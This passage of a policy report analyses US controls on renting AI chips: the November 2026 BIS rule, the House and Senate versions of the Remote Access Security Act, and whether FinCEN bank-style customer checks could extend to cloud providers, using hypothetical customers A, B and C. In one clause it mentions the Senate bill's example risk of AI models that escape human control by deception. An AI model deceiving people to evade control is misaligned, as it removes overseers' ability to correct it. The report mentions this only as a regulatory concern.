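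Section 744.24 does not cover Customer C, the American who seems to be building hacking tools. But BIS requires licenses to export some hacking software, so C could come to its attention by selling tools abroad. The bureau would then be investigating the sale, and C's cloud account would at most provide evidence.

### Earlier steps in 2026

BIS receives few reports about customers under the November rule. An operator tells the bureau about its Chinese customers when it applies for a license, and an operator that believes it does not need a license reports nothing.

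The bureau had tried something closer to regular customer reporting in January. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to export certain chips to China and Macau. To qualify, exporters must meet conditions, several of which concern cloud customers.

According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, an exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or have an ultimate parent there. The exporter must also verify customer checks, physical security, and limits on remote access and on moving model weights. An American laboratory with no financial stake in the deal must test the chips to confirm their technical capabilities. Applications that do not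 qualify still face a presumption of denial.

These terms would give BIS customer names, which the 2024 proposal would not have done routinely. BIS can get the names because exporters will accept conditions in return for its approval. The bureau could attach similar conditions to licenses under § 744.24. It would then have customer lists from data centers that openly serve large Chinese customers, but not from those that are hiding such customers or have failed to notice them.

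The May 2026 guidance on enforcement dealt only with purchases. It restated a requirement, dating from October 2023, for a license to sell advanced chips to a company like A. Restating it was probably worthwhile because, as Morrison Foerster explains, the government's decision in 2025 not to enforce the Diffusion Rule left companies unsure which older guidance still applied. BIS calls the November control a "logical extension" of this requirement, which is fair because A previously needed a license to buy 400 chips but not to rent them.

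### The bureau's resources and enforcement record

BIS has relevant technical staff. It applies the TPP measure in its daily licensing work, and the rule's technical contact is the director of a division for AI, computers and telecommunications. The staff are used to judging chips and buyers, but they have less experience using the evidence a cloud provider can supply, such as a cluster's power draw and network traffic, to work out what a customer is doing.

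The bureau's budget is small for the work. In spring 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million that Congress had set aside for the bureau. The Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reports that senators protested that this was 10.5 percent of the bureau's total budget, which would put the total at about $190 million. The $450 million request that Avellar and Grunewald described as pending in July 2026 would more than double that. The money also has to cover everything else the bureau controls, and that list is growing. On November 20, one day after the remote access rule took effect, BIS was due to take over export licensing for certain gun silencers from the State Department, according to Newsroom America.

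The November rule adds license applications for five more countries and for any data center with enough Chinese customers. The bureau has chosen to review applications for these data centers case by case, which takes more staff time than automatic approval or refusal.

BIS has much stronger enforcement powers than the office that would have run the 2024 proposal. Its special agents can make arrests and conduct searches. The 2018 law caps the civil penalty for each violation at $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If A's chips are worth $40,000 each, an operator that unlawfully transferred all 400 to A's use could owe $32 million. Willful violations can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. The bureau can also cut a company off from American exports, which a foreign data center operator may fear more than a fine it could refuse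 to pay.

The bureau uses these powers. In 2023 Seagate, a maker of hard drives, agreed to pay $300 million for sales to the Chinese company Huawei without licenses. In July 2025 the chip-design software company Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million to settle civil and criminal cases over sales to a Chinese military university. The university had bought under another name, and according to the Justice Department, employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew who the real customer was. Customer verification is meant to catch this type of deception, and the case depended on what people inside the company knew. According to a headline from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, carried by Newsroom America in October 2026, export control fines were three times their recent average, though a few large settlements can produce a figure like that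 in any year.

These cases also took a long time. Cadence's sales ran from 2015 to 2021, and it settled four years later. A developer that rents chips for six months to train a model would have finished long before investigators brought a case, so the bureau would need a way to act on a customer during the rental.

Under most of its use-based controls, BIS can send a company what exporters call an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that a particular sale, customer or use requires a license. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. In August 2022, BIS used a letter to stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, weeks before it published general rules. Officials could also use a letter to act on classified evidence that a data center's Singaporean customer is really Chinese, because they can name the customer without disclosing the evidence. But a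 letter binds only the company that receives it. Competitors may not know about it and could take on the same customer.

### Promoting trade and restricting it

The Commerce Department's main job is to help American business. The bureau's published mission combines national security with economic objectives and the promotion of American leadership in strategic technology. When BIS announced the November rule, it mentioned promoting the global adoption of American technology and protecting that technology in the same sentence.

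A lead agency benefits from a history with exporters because its officials know what a license delay costs and which customers could easily buy elsewhere. An agency with no stake in sales might set rules so strict that foreign customers moved to Chinese suppliers, where the United States could not monitor them.

However, the bureau's decisions can become subject to negotiation. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20, a chip the company had designed to fall within the limits for China. In July the government said it would grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. If the security reasons for the restriction were sound in April, a share of the revenue did not address them. Cloud providers could reasonably wonder whether a finding about one of their customers would last through the next round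 of trade talks.

Industry also has less contact with the bureau than it would like. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), a CSIS analysis published a week before the rule, describes Commerce as emphasizing enforcement more and engaging less with companies. That approach may suit a case like Cadence's, where employees knew the truth, but it suits § 744.24 less well because an honest operator has to work out for itself what "linked" means and how much due diligence counts as robust.

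### Who wrote the rule

In its press release, BIS credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign and security policy staff, with writing and directing the rule. The bureau gave no reason. Before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported, citing two people familiar with the process, that Commerce was finalizing the rule and that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

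The two accounts can be reconciled if the bureau did the technical drafting and the other two settled the policy. The White House often reviews important export rules, but the bureau may have been unusual in publicizing its involvement. Officials who expected complaints from chip companies or foreign governments would have had a motive to shift responsibility elsewhere. The bureau also needed Treasury's skill in tracing corporate ownership. Treasury staff do this regularly because the department runs financial sanctions that extend to companies a sanctioned person owns, and oversees limits on American investment in Chinese AI companies.

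The Commerce Department administers the rule, and questions and comments go to BIS. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, and the rule's summary gives Treasury no role in that decision. BIS therefore does two of the three things that define a lead agency, receiving the reports and answering for enforcement. The third is writing the rule, and someone else did at least part of that.

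That arrangement could cause trouble when the rule needs interpreting. The 2018 law exempts export control decisions from most ordinary court review, so companies are mainly limited to constitutional claims and arguing that the bureau has exceeded its statutory authority. An operator that disagrees with the bureau about whether two data centers are linked will usually have to accept the bureau's answer, and its staff may have to ask Treasury what the phrase was supposed to cover.

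## The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate chip rentals directly. BIS's November 2026 rule affects rentals only when someone ships the chip or changes its use. The bill would add "remote access" by a foreign person to the Export Control Reform Act, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS could then require a license for the access and punish anyone who went ahead without one.

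Congress has considered the idea for more than two years. An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* (2024), went to the Senate in September 2024 and lapsed with that Congress. The current House bill, H.R. 2683, dates to April 2025, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker entry, *Remote Access Security Act*. Its sponsor is Michael Lawler, a New York Republican. According to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), he brought it to the floor on January 12, 2026, by moving to suspend the rules, a procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that it passed 369–22. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a bill with different text, S. 3519, in December 2025.

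### What the bill would let BIS do

Most of the bill consists of small insertions. Where the 2018 act gives BIS a power over exports, the bill adds remote access, and several existing tools would then work on cloud customers:

- BIS could require a license for a rental, and attach conditions to it.
- BIS keeps lists of foreign companies that nobody may supply with controlled goods without a license. It could extend this ban to renting.
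- It could send cloud providers "is-informed" letters about particular customers.
- The act lets BIS require measures for compliance with "export controls". Both texts shorten this to "controls", so BIS could require providers to run customer checks.
- The act's fines and prison terms would apply, and BIS could bar a violator from renting controlled chips at all.

The duty to verify customers would come from the license requirement, because a provider that needs a license to serve certain customers has to identify them. Neither text mentions verification or sets a threshold in chips or computing power, so BIS would have to write those details into regulations. A provider's duties would therefore not change on the day the president signed the bill.

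### The House and Senate texts

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* is much broader than the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

| | House text (H.R. 2683) | Senate text (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any "foreign person" | A "foreign person of concern", tied to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia |
| Access to what | Anything under the export law | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
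| By what route | Any "network connection" | Infrastructure-as-a-service only |
| From where | Anywhere other than where the item is | The same, but also outside the United States |
| Required finding | Use "could pose a serious risk" | Use "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
| State of mind | "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent" | Not stated |
| Expiry | None | Ten years after enactment |
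| Informing Congress | Briefings to two committees | Briefings to Congress and a public report within a year |

In both texts the commerce secretary makes the finding about risk. "Could pose" is easy to satisfy for almost any advanced chip. "Has demonstrated" seems to require evidence of past harm or misuse, which is an awkward test when officials want to prevent the danger. The Senate text gives examples: training AI models that substantially help people make weapons of mass destruction, attack computer systems automatically or escape human control by deception; using tools built mainly for offensive hacking; and surveillance designed to undermine human rights. The list follows the words "such as", so the secretary could rely on other risks. Since most export control decisions are exempt from ordinary court review, the difference between the two phrases would probably matter more in a congressional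 hearing than in a lawsuit.

The House's wording on state of mind is harder to interpret. It describes access "by a foreign person", so grammatically the customer must act purposefully or negligently, but customers nearly always log in on purpose. The wording makes a practical difference only if it applies to the provider, which might knowingly serve a forbidden customer or carelessly fail to notice one.

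The House text's "negligent" standard may be lenient toward providers, because BIS can already impose civil penalties on exporters who did not know they were breaking the rules. If the House's wording applies to providers, a careful provider deceived by a customer would have committed no violation. The Senate text does not address this, so BIS could fine that provider unless its regulations said otherwise. For criminal cases, the House text expressly keeps the existing standard, under which a violation must be willful.

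The two texts also differ on software. An "item" under the 2018 act can be software or technology as well as hardware, so under the House text BIS could control a Chinese engineer's use of chip-design software that runs on a vendor's server in California, a use the bureau's older opinions left uncontrolled. The Senate text covers only infrastructure-as-a-service, as the National Institute of Standards and Technology defines it, so it does not cover an ordinary subscription to an online program.

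Congress would get more information under the Senate text. Both versions require the commerce secretary to keep lawmakers informed of planned regulations, including the risk they address and their economic effect. Under the House text, the secretary would inform the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees, but BIS would not need their approval. The Senate text also requires information on the competitiveness of American cloud companies. The public report it requires must recommend ways to protect license applicants' privacy, reduce their costs and speed up decisions.

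### Customers A, B and C under the bill

Both texts cover Customer A, the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese AI company, because it uses American chips over a network from outside the United States. BIS would still need to make its finding about risk and write a regulation.

A's easiest way around the November rule is to split its rentals between providers, so that no single data center knows the total. The bill would give BIS a better way to respond. BIS could require A, which does know the total, to get a license once its combined rentals passed some limit. Nothing would make A apply, and a fine against a Malaysian company is hard to collect. But BIS could put A on its lists, and every provider using American chips would then have to refuse it. If A responded by setting up another company, providers would have to look for the same owner behind the new name.

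Both texts also cover chips in American data centers, which is probably their most important addition to BIS's current powers. That matters for customer B, the Delaware company with hidden foreign owners and chips in Virginia.

The House text is broader than the Senate text but may fit B less well. The 2018 act treats a company incorporated in the United States as American, whoever owns it, so B is not a "foreign person". BIS would have to argue that B's owners are the ones using the chips, which is easy if they log in from abroad and harder if they direct American staff. The Senate definition includes any entity whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, so it would cover a Delaware subsidiary. But the Senate text would apply to B only if B's staff connect from outside the United States and its owners come from one of the four countries, so it would not apply if the owners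 are Emirati.

Neither text explains how a provider would discover the owners behind B's front man. The provider could check who pays the bills and where the staff log in from. Regular logins from Shanghai to an account with only American personnel would justify more questions. But a relay service can make a login seem to come from New Jersey, and a bank account in B's own name would not reveal the owners.

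If an intelligence agency knew who owned B, BIS could send the provider an is-informed letter, and the provider would cut B off during the rental. That would be an improvement, because BIS can do little now about remote use of a chip in Virginia. But the government would have identified the owners, and the provider's checks would have contributed perhaps a name and some payment records.

Neither text covers Customer C, the US citizen who seems to be building hacking tools, because each applies only to foreign persons. The Senate's list of risks includes using tools designed mainly for offensive hacking, which may well describe what C is doing, but it would matter only if a foreign person of concern did it. If C gave a hacker in Russia the password, the hacker's access could fall within the bill, but C's own use would not.

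### The arguments, tested against the texts

Supporters say the bill closes a loophole. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) states that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also support the bill.

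This argument has weakened since January because the November rule now covers large rentals in foreign data centers. The bill would still extend coverage to American data centers and smaller rentals. It would also give BIS a firmer legal basis if an operator challenged the rule in court.

Some supporters overstate what the bill would do. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from the advocacy arm of a Washington think tank, says that under the bill foreign adversaries "can no longer reach controlled American technology" that they cannot buy. The bill would let BIS control remote access, but adversaries would lose access only if the bureau used that power and providers could recognize them. B shows how hard it can be to recognize them. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) quotes the House committee on competition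 with China, which also spoke of restricting "foreign adversaries". That phrase fits the Senate text better than the version the House passed, which would let BIS control access by a Canadian hospital.

Critics object to the cost, the loss of foreign business, the vague standards and the effect on people who use ordinary cloud services.

The cost depends on how many customers a provider must check, which neither text specifies. The Senate text concerns only four countries, so it would require fewer licenses, which matters to a bureau short of staff. But it would not be much cheaper for providers, because tracing owners is the expensive part. A provider looking for Chinese parent companies would still have to ask every sizable corporate customer about its owners. A threshold like the November rule's would save more money than a shorter list of countries, because it would exempt most customers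 from checks.

Commenters warned that the 2024 proposal could drive foreign customers away from American cloud companies, and the bill could do the same. A customer could have escaped the 2024 proposal by moving to a Malaysian company with the same Nvidia chips, but the bill's license requirement could still apply to those chips. To avoid it, the customer would have to find chips outside American jurisdiction, which are generally less capable. The risk of losing customers is therefore smaller under the bill in the short run, though a rule that burdened customers in friendly countries would give them a reason to buy Chinese chips later. The House text permits such a rule, while the Senate text mostly doesn't.

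The complaint about vagueness is fair. A provider cannot tell from the word "negligent" whether it must check a customer's incorporation papers or hire an investigator. BIS could largely solve this by publishing a list of checks that count as reasonable care, which the bill would allow but not require. Until it does, cautious providers would probably turn away customers with unusual ownership, including many innocent ones.

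The House text is also broad enough to worry ordinary users. A "network connection" includes webmail and chatbots, and the foreign person need not be abroad. A German student in Boston who uses a university computer in another building meets most of the definition. The secretary would have to find a serious risk before BIS could regulate any of this, and BIS would have no interest in the student. But the student's protection would still depend on the judgment of the secretary and the bureau, whereas the Senate text excludes the student by law.

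Passing the Senate text could unintentionally open the November rule to challenge. The rule applies to customers from more than 20 countries, while the Senate text covers four. A data center serving a Belarusian company, for example, could argue that Congress had decided whose remote access BIS may control. BIS would reply that its rule controls chips and relies on older powers. The Senate text has no sentence preserving those powers, and adding one would avoid the dispute.

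### The bill and the 2027 defense bill

In early December 2026 the Remote Access Security Act was not law. The House bill and S. 3519 had both gone to the Senate Banking Committee. Unless Congress passes the Act before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, is a common way around this problem because Congress passes it every year. In June Lawler submitted the House text as a proposed addition to it, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The House passed its defense bill in July, as House Republicans (2026) announced. But the export controls that went forward in the Senate were in other bills. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report on the senator's site, named three:

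- The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced AI chips abroad.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

On December 3, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip bills for the first time, according to Politico as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach them to the defense bill.

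The Remote Access Security Act is not one of the three, but part of it may pass inside another bill. Faisal writes that the AI Overwatch Act also targets Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers, in language that McCormick backs. McCormick is the lead sponsor of S. 3519, so the language may come from that bill. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) quotes Banks, the sponsor of the AI Overwatch Act, as saying that McCormick and two other senators had export control legislation "baked into that bill as well", but Banks did not say what McCormick's part was. If the final wording covers only overseas data centers, it will apply to A but not B.

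The rest of the package would do little to verify cloud customers. The chips A uses are in a Malaysian data center that may have bought them lawfully, so tracking their location would reveal nothing about A. Nvidia announced the same week that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software, which would also reveal nothing about customers like A.

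Opposition comes from Beijing and from some American conservatives. Chow (2026) quotes the Chinese embassy's warning about "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Tiahrt (2026) argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that Congress should leave chip controls out of the defense bill to avoid harming the American AI chip industry. As of December 7, Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the controls.

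## FinCEN and the extension of bank rules to cloud providers

Neither the November rule nor the Remote Access Security Act covers an American who rents chips from an American company. Banks, by contrast, must identify domestic customers as well as foreign ones, and must report suspicious behavior by either to the government. FinCEN, a Treasury bureau, administers these requirements under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970.

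### How a bank checks its customers

A bank asks a new customer for a name, address, date of birth and identification number. It checks these against documents or databases until it has a reasonable belief about who the customer is. Commerce reused this reasonable belief standard in its 2024 proposal for cloud providers.

If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners. Under FinCEN's Customer Due Diligence Rule of 2016, these are everyone who holds at least 25 percent of the company, plus one person who runs it. The bank confirms that the people named are real, but it can usually take the company's word that they are the beneficial owners, unless it knows something that casts doubt on this.

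WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes changes to this rule that FinCEN proposed on November 17, 2026. Banks would no longer have to collect the same ownership information each time a company opens another account, an exemption FinCEN had already granted by special order. To carry out an executive order by President Trump, the proposal also confirms that banks may ask about immigration status when other risk factors justify it. Cloud providers might see their identity checks expanded in a similar way, because a government can easily find new uses for checks that companies already run.

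Once the account is open, the bank monitors it for activity that doesn't fit the customer, such as a florist suddenly receiving large transfers from abroad. The bank also rates customers by risk and examines the riskier ones more closely. Software does most of the initial sorting, and staff review its alerts.

When activity worth $5,000 or more looks suspicious, the bank generally has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN. It must not tell the customer about the report. It must also report cash transactions above $10,000, suspicious or not.

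Two sections of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 help investigators and banks share information. Under section 314(a), an investigator gives FinCEN the name of someone reasonably suspected of terrorism or money laundering, and FinCEN asks thousands of institutions whether they have dealt with that person. Section 314(b) protects banks registered with FinCEN from lawsuits when they share information with each other about suspected laundering or terrorism.

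FinCEN leaves most examinations to other agencies. Banking regulators examine banks, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) examines businesses that have no other federal examiner, such as money transmitters. Examiners read the written program, test a sample of accounts and ask why the business didn't report particular alerts.

FinCEN can fine violators, and the Justice Department can prosecute willful ones. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and agreed to pay about $3 billion to several agencies, including $1.3 billion to FinCEN. For years the bank had not monitored most of its transactions, and some employees had accepted gift cards from a launderer. In August 2026 FinCEN fined the brokerage UBS Financial Services $125 million, FinCEN's largest penalty against a broker, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). FinCEN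 had penalized the firm once before.

### What the system produces

About 335,000 banks and other businesses file reports with FinCEN. In the 2025 fiscal year they filed 4.8 million SARs, up from 4.3 million in 2022, and 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Staff at 464 agencies can search the reports directly.

Investigators use the reports heavily, though often after a case has begun. IRS criminal investigators searched them in 94 percent of their cases, but only 11.7 percent of the investigations they opened that year started from one. The FBI linked 38.8 percent of its active complex financial crime investigations and 15.1 percent of its international terrorism investigations to suspicious activity reports or cash reports.

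Most individual SARs probably contribute little. FinCEN gives figures for five FBI programs, whose subjects appeared in about 20,000 SARs, or 0.4 percent of the year's total. The true share of useful reports must be higher, since hundreds of other agencies search them and a report can become useful years later. FinCEN's review gives no overall figure. It reports a survey in which 91 percent of users found the data valuable, but FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit what the results can show.

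Investigators used section 314(a) to ask about 6,883 people and companies in 2025 and received 64,259 positive responses, about nine for each name, which shows how widely suspects spread their business. Sharing between banks under section 314(b) is growing from a low base. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025) counted 48,223 SARs that mentioned it, and the 2025 figure was about 65,500, or 1.4 percent of all SARs.

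The system is expensive for banks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products, that financial institutions in the United States spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. That comes to about $9,500 for each SAR filed that year, although the money also pays for identity checks, cash reports and screening against sanctions lists. The government spends far less. The 2024 federal budget set aside $229 million for FinCEN, with funding for 350 staff, or roughly one employee for every 960 businesses that file reports.

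Since 2025 FinCEN has been reducing its requirements for companies. Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* reports that the bureau credits its deregulation with $10 billion in savings. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed to judge compliance programs more by their results than by their procedures, according to Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). Once a bank had set up an effective program, regulators would generally act only on a "significant or systemic failure" to maintain it, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that in November FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old plan to collect more identifying information on cross-border transfers and extend the requirement to cryptocurrency.

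The change that matters most to cloud providers is FinCEN's decision in August 2026 to permanently exempt companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 had required FinCEN to build a register of the people behind American companies, and Egan and Heim expected it to make shell companies less useful for hiding who rents computing. Now only some foreign companies registered to do business in the country must report, and only their non-American owners. The law remains, and in October the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to it, as Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* reports, so a later administration could write a new rule that covers American companies again.

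### Could Treasury cover cloud providers without Congress?

Most duties under the Bank Secrecy Act fall on a "financial institution", which the U.S. Code's *Definitions and application* defines with a list of 26 items. The list includes travel agencies, car dealers, pawnbrokers and telegraph companies, but not cloud providers.

The last two items on the list let Treasury add other businesses. Clause (Z) covers businesses whose cash records would be very useful to police, tax officials or regulators. Cloud providers mostly take cards and bank transfers, so this clause doesn't help Treasury add them. Clause (Y) covers any activity that Treasury determines, by regulation, to be "similar to, related to, or a substitute for" what a listed business does.

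Clause (Y) seems a weak basis for extending bank rules to cloud providers, even though almost any business is related to banking in some way. Telegraph companies are presumably on the list because people used them to wire money, which weakens the argument that a cloud provider is the modern equivalent. Treasury might have a stronger case with cryptocurrency, because a thief can rent chips with stolen cards and use them to mine coins, turning stolen credit into money. That might justify checks on such rentals, but the reasoning doesn't apply to training an AI model.

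Earlier extensions suggest how far Treasury can go by itself.

| Business | How the Act came to cover it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Casinos | Treasury regulation in 1985; Congress added them to the list in 1994 | Covered |
| Money transmitters | Listed early as licensed senders of money; Congress added informal networks in 2001 and substitutes for currency in 2021 | Covered |
| Residential real estate | People involved in closings listed since 1988; local orders from 2016; national rule in 2024 | A Texas court struck down the rule in March 2026; appeals continue |
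| Investment advisers | Treasury rule in 2024, relying on clause (Y) | Postponed to 2028 |
| Antiquities dealers | Congress added them in 2021, subject to Treasury rules | The Code still shows the change as pending |

Casinos are the most encouraging precedent, because Treasury acted first and Congress agreed nine years later. But casinos, like banks, hold customers' deposits, give credit and exchange cash. Unlike cloud providers, every business in the table handles money or sells things that people use to store it.

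FinCEN's real estate rule shows what can go wrong even for a business on the list. The rule required a report whenever a company or trust bought a home without a mortgage, at any price. FinCEN expected at least 800,000 reports a year and a first-year cost of $428 million to $690 million, or roughly $680 a report. That is about 17 times what Commerce assumed a cloud provider would spend on an identity check. Reporting began on March 1, 2026, and stopped less than three weeks later.

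In *Flowers Title Companies, LLC v. Bessent* (2026), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas held that the Bank Secrecy Act authorizes reports of "suspicious" transactions, and that a whole category of purchases does not become suspicious because some criminals use it. FinCEN had pointed out that 42 percent of the purchases reported under its local orders involved someone who was already the subject of a suspicious activity report. The judge replied that banks might be reporting too many people. FinCEN also relied on its power to make businesses keep "appropriate procedures, including the collection and reporting of certain information". The judge read this as covering procedures for duties that other parts of the Act impose, and so found that it did not authorize the new reports.

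A federal judge in Florida had reached the opposite conclusion in February (Gibson Dunn, *FinCEN’s Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule Vacated Nationwide*). FinCEN has appealed the Texas ruling, arguing in its brief that the judge misapplied his own reading of the law (MLex, *US judge 'misapplied' statutory interpretation in real estate rule, FinCEN says*, 2026). Business groups are also opposing the rule in the Florida case (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Coalition Amicus Brief Fidelity National Financial Inc. v. Bessent*, 2026). Neither appeals court seems to have ruled yet.

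If the Texas reading survives, Treasury could not require a report on every large chip rental, even from providers that the Act clearly covered. Renting 3,000 chips is unusual, but it isn't evidence of wrongdoing. Treasury's power over procedures also extends to "nonfinancial trades or businesses", but that doesn't let it skip the definition. The procedures must help businesses comply with the Act or guard against money laundering, terrorist financing or other illicit finance, and training a model is none of these.

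FinCEN's experience with investment advisers shows how long it can take to extend bank rules to a new industry. Clause (Y) fits advisers far better than it fits cloud providers, because advisers manage other people's money. But FinCEN failed several times to cover them fully, most recently in 2015, according to American Banker's *Treasury pauses AML rule for investment advisors*. It finished a rule in 2024, then moved the starting date from January 2026 to January 2028. FinCEN estimated that the delay would save about $1.45 billion in direct compliance costs, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Delays AML Rules for Investment Advisers by Two Years*.

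FinCEN has a faster tool, the geographic targeting order, which imposes extra reporting in a particular area for up to 180 days at a time. It applies only to businesses that already fall under the Act, though it might otherwise suit a business concentrated in a few places, such as the data centers of northern Virginia. The courts have also become less tolerant of these orders. Welsch (2026), in *Ninth Circuit upholds block on FinCEN US-Mexico border cash reporting rule*, describes a July ruling that FinCEN had probably broken federal rulemaking requirements when it lowered the threshold for cash reports near the Mexican border. FinCEN reissued the order in September for a smaller area that excluded California and Arizona.

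Treasury would therefore almost certainly need Congress to act. The amendment could be short, since Congress has added businesses to the list several times. Listing cloud providers would also give Treasury a broad power to require reports, because a SAR can concern a possible violation of any law or regulation, including export rules and hacking laws. That power would not cover a company that trains a dangerous model without breaking any law, so Congress would have to write a separate duty for that case.

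### The case for copying the bank system

Egan and Heim started from the bank rules in 2023. Their scheme would have cloud providers identify large customers and their owners, watch for changes in usage, report high-risk customers to the government and cut off those that break the rules. A provider would warn a customer's account managers at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the computing threshold, and would end access at 100 percent if the checks were still incomplete.

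They proposed putting a new unit in the Commerce Department in charge, rather than FinCEN, and having it draw on expertise from FinCEN, BIS and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. One reason was that the 2021 executive order had already given Commerce the job of verifying foreign cloud customers. The Commerce proposal that followed in January 2024 did not include a general duty to report suspicious customers.

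The duty to report may be the most valuable part of the bank rules to copy, because an agency that collects reports from many companies can find patterns that no single company sees. In September 2026, FinCEN published an analysis of cryptocurrency investment scams that used 33,904 reports filed over 27 months and identified about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity. An agency that received reports from every cloud provider could similarly look for customers who reuse a payment card or a company director across several accounts.

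Section 314(a) would be useful even without routine reports. An investigator who suspected one developer could ask every provider about it at once, and providers would share information only about that developer. This would help with customers that split their rentals among providers, a problem that neither the 2024 proposal nor the November rule handles well. Congress would have to amend the section, which now requires suspicion of terrorism or money laundering.

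A version of section 314(b) could resolve the antitrust concerns that have made competing providers wary of comparing customers. Egan and Heim suggest that Congress could protect such sharing by statute. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest to each other.

Bank law also directly addresses splitting. When banks began reporting cash transactions above $10,000, customers started making smaller deposits at several branches or on different days to avoid the reports. Congress made this "structuring" a crime, even if the money was legally earned. A similar offense for computing could make it a crime for a customer to keep each rental just below a reporting threshold to avoid a report, which would otherwise be legal.

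FinCEN also rewards whistleblowers, and it evaluated 198 new tips and referrals in 2025. Egan and Heim recommend rewarding whistleblowers at cloud providers too, because employees may be the only people who know that a sales team ignored warning signs.

### Objections

Banks have good reason to report too much. Missing a money launderer can cost a bank a fortune, as TD Bank found, while an unnecessary SAR takes some staff time and the law protects the bank from being sued over it. Cloud providers would have the same incentive and less experience. Suppose that 10,000 customers rent enough chips to attract monitoring and that ten of them are misusing the chips. Software with a 5 percent error rate, the figure that worried Heim and colleagues, would flag nine or ten of those ten and about 500 honest customers. If providers reported every flagged customer, about 98 percent of the reports would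 be about innocent ones.

But the number of reports depends on the threshold. Egan and Heim wanted a threshold high enough to cover only a handful of models in 2023. If 200 customers were above it, the same software would produce about ten mistaken reports, few enough for an official to telephone each company. Egan and Heim expected the number of customers above a fixed threshold to grow as developers used more computing, so the agency would have to raise the threshold or hire more people. FinCEN has more experience collecting millions of reports than examining a few dozen closely, which requires engineers.

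FinCEN's system also has no examiners who understand computing. If Congress added cloud providers to the list, the job would fall by default to the IRS, because the banking regulators have no authority over them. An IRS examiner could check whether a provider had copied a customer's passport, but deciding whether the provider should have noticed that a customer who claimed to be running a chatbot was really training a model would require someone who can read cluster records. Egan and Heim recognize that providers would know much more than their regulator, and recommend bringing in outside experts so that the regulator does not come to depend on the industry. Their proposed Commerce unit would have faced the same shortage in 2023, but it would have been in the same department as the government's AI specialists.

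Nobody has agreed on what suspicious computing looks like. Bank staff can learn from decades of prosecutions and from FinCEN, which published 12 alerts, advisories and analyses in fiscal year 2025 on subjects from sextortion to oil smuggling. Egan and Heim list seven possible marks of a high-risk customer. Six concern who the customer is or where its money comes from, such as a place on a sanctions list or an unclear source of funds. Only one, a request for far more computing than leading models normally need, is mainly about the computing. Egan and Heim also suggest watching for use that doesn't match the stated purpose, but a legitimate company may change its plans mid-contract.

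This objection has less force for export control, where the main concern is who the customer is, so FinCEN's methods would suit that problem quite well. They are weakest for finding dangerous AI, because a developer with honest owners and legitimate funding can still have a reckless training plan.

### Customers A, B and C under a FinCEN-style regime

Assume that Congress has added cloud providers to the list and that Treasury has written rules like those for banks.

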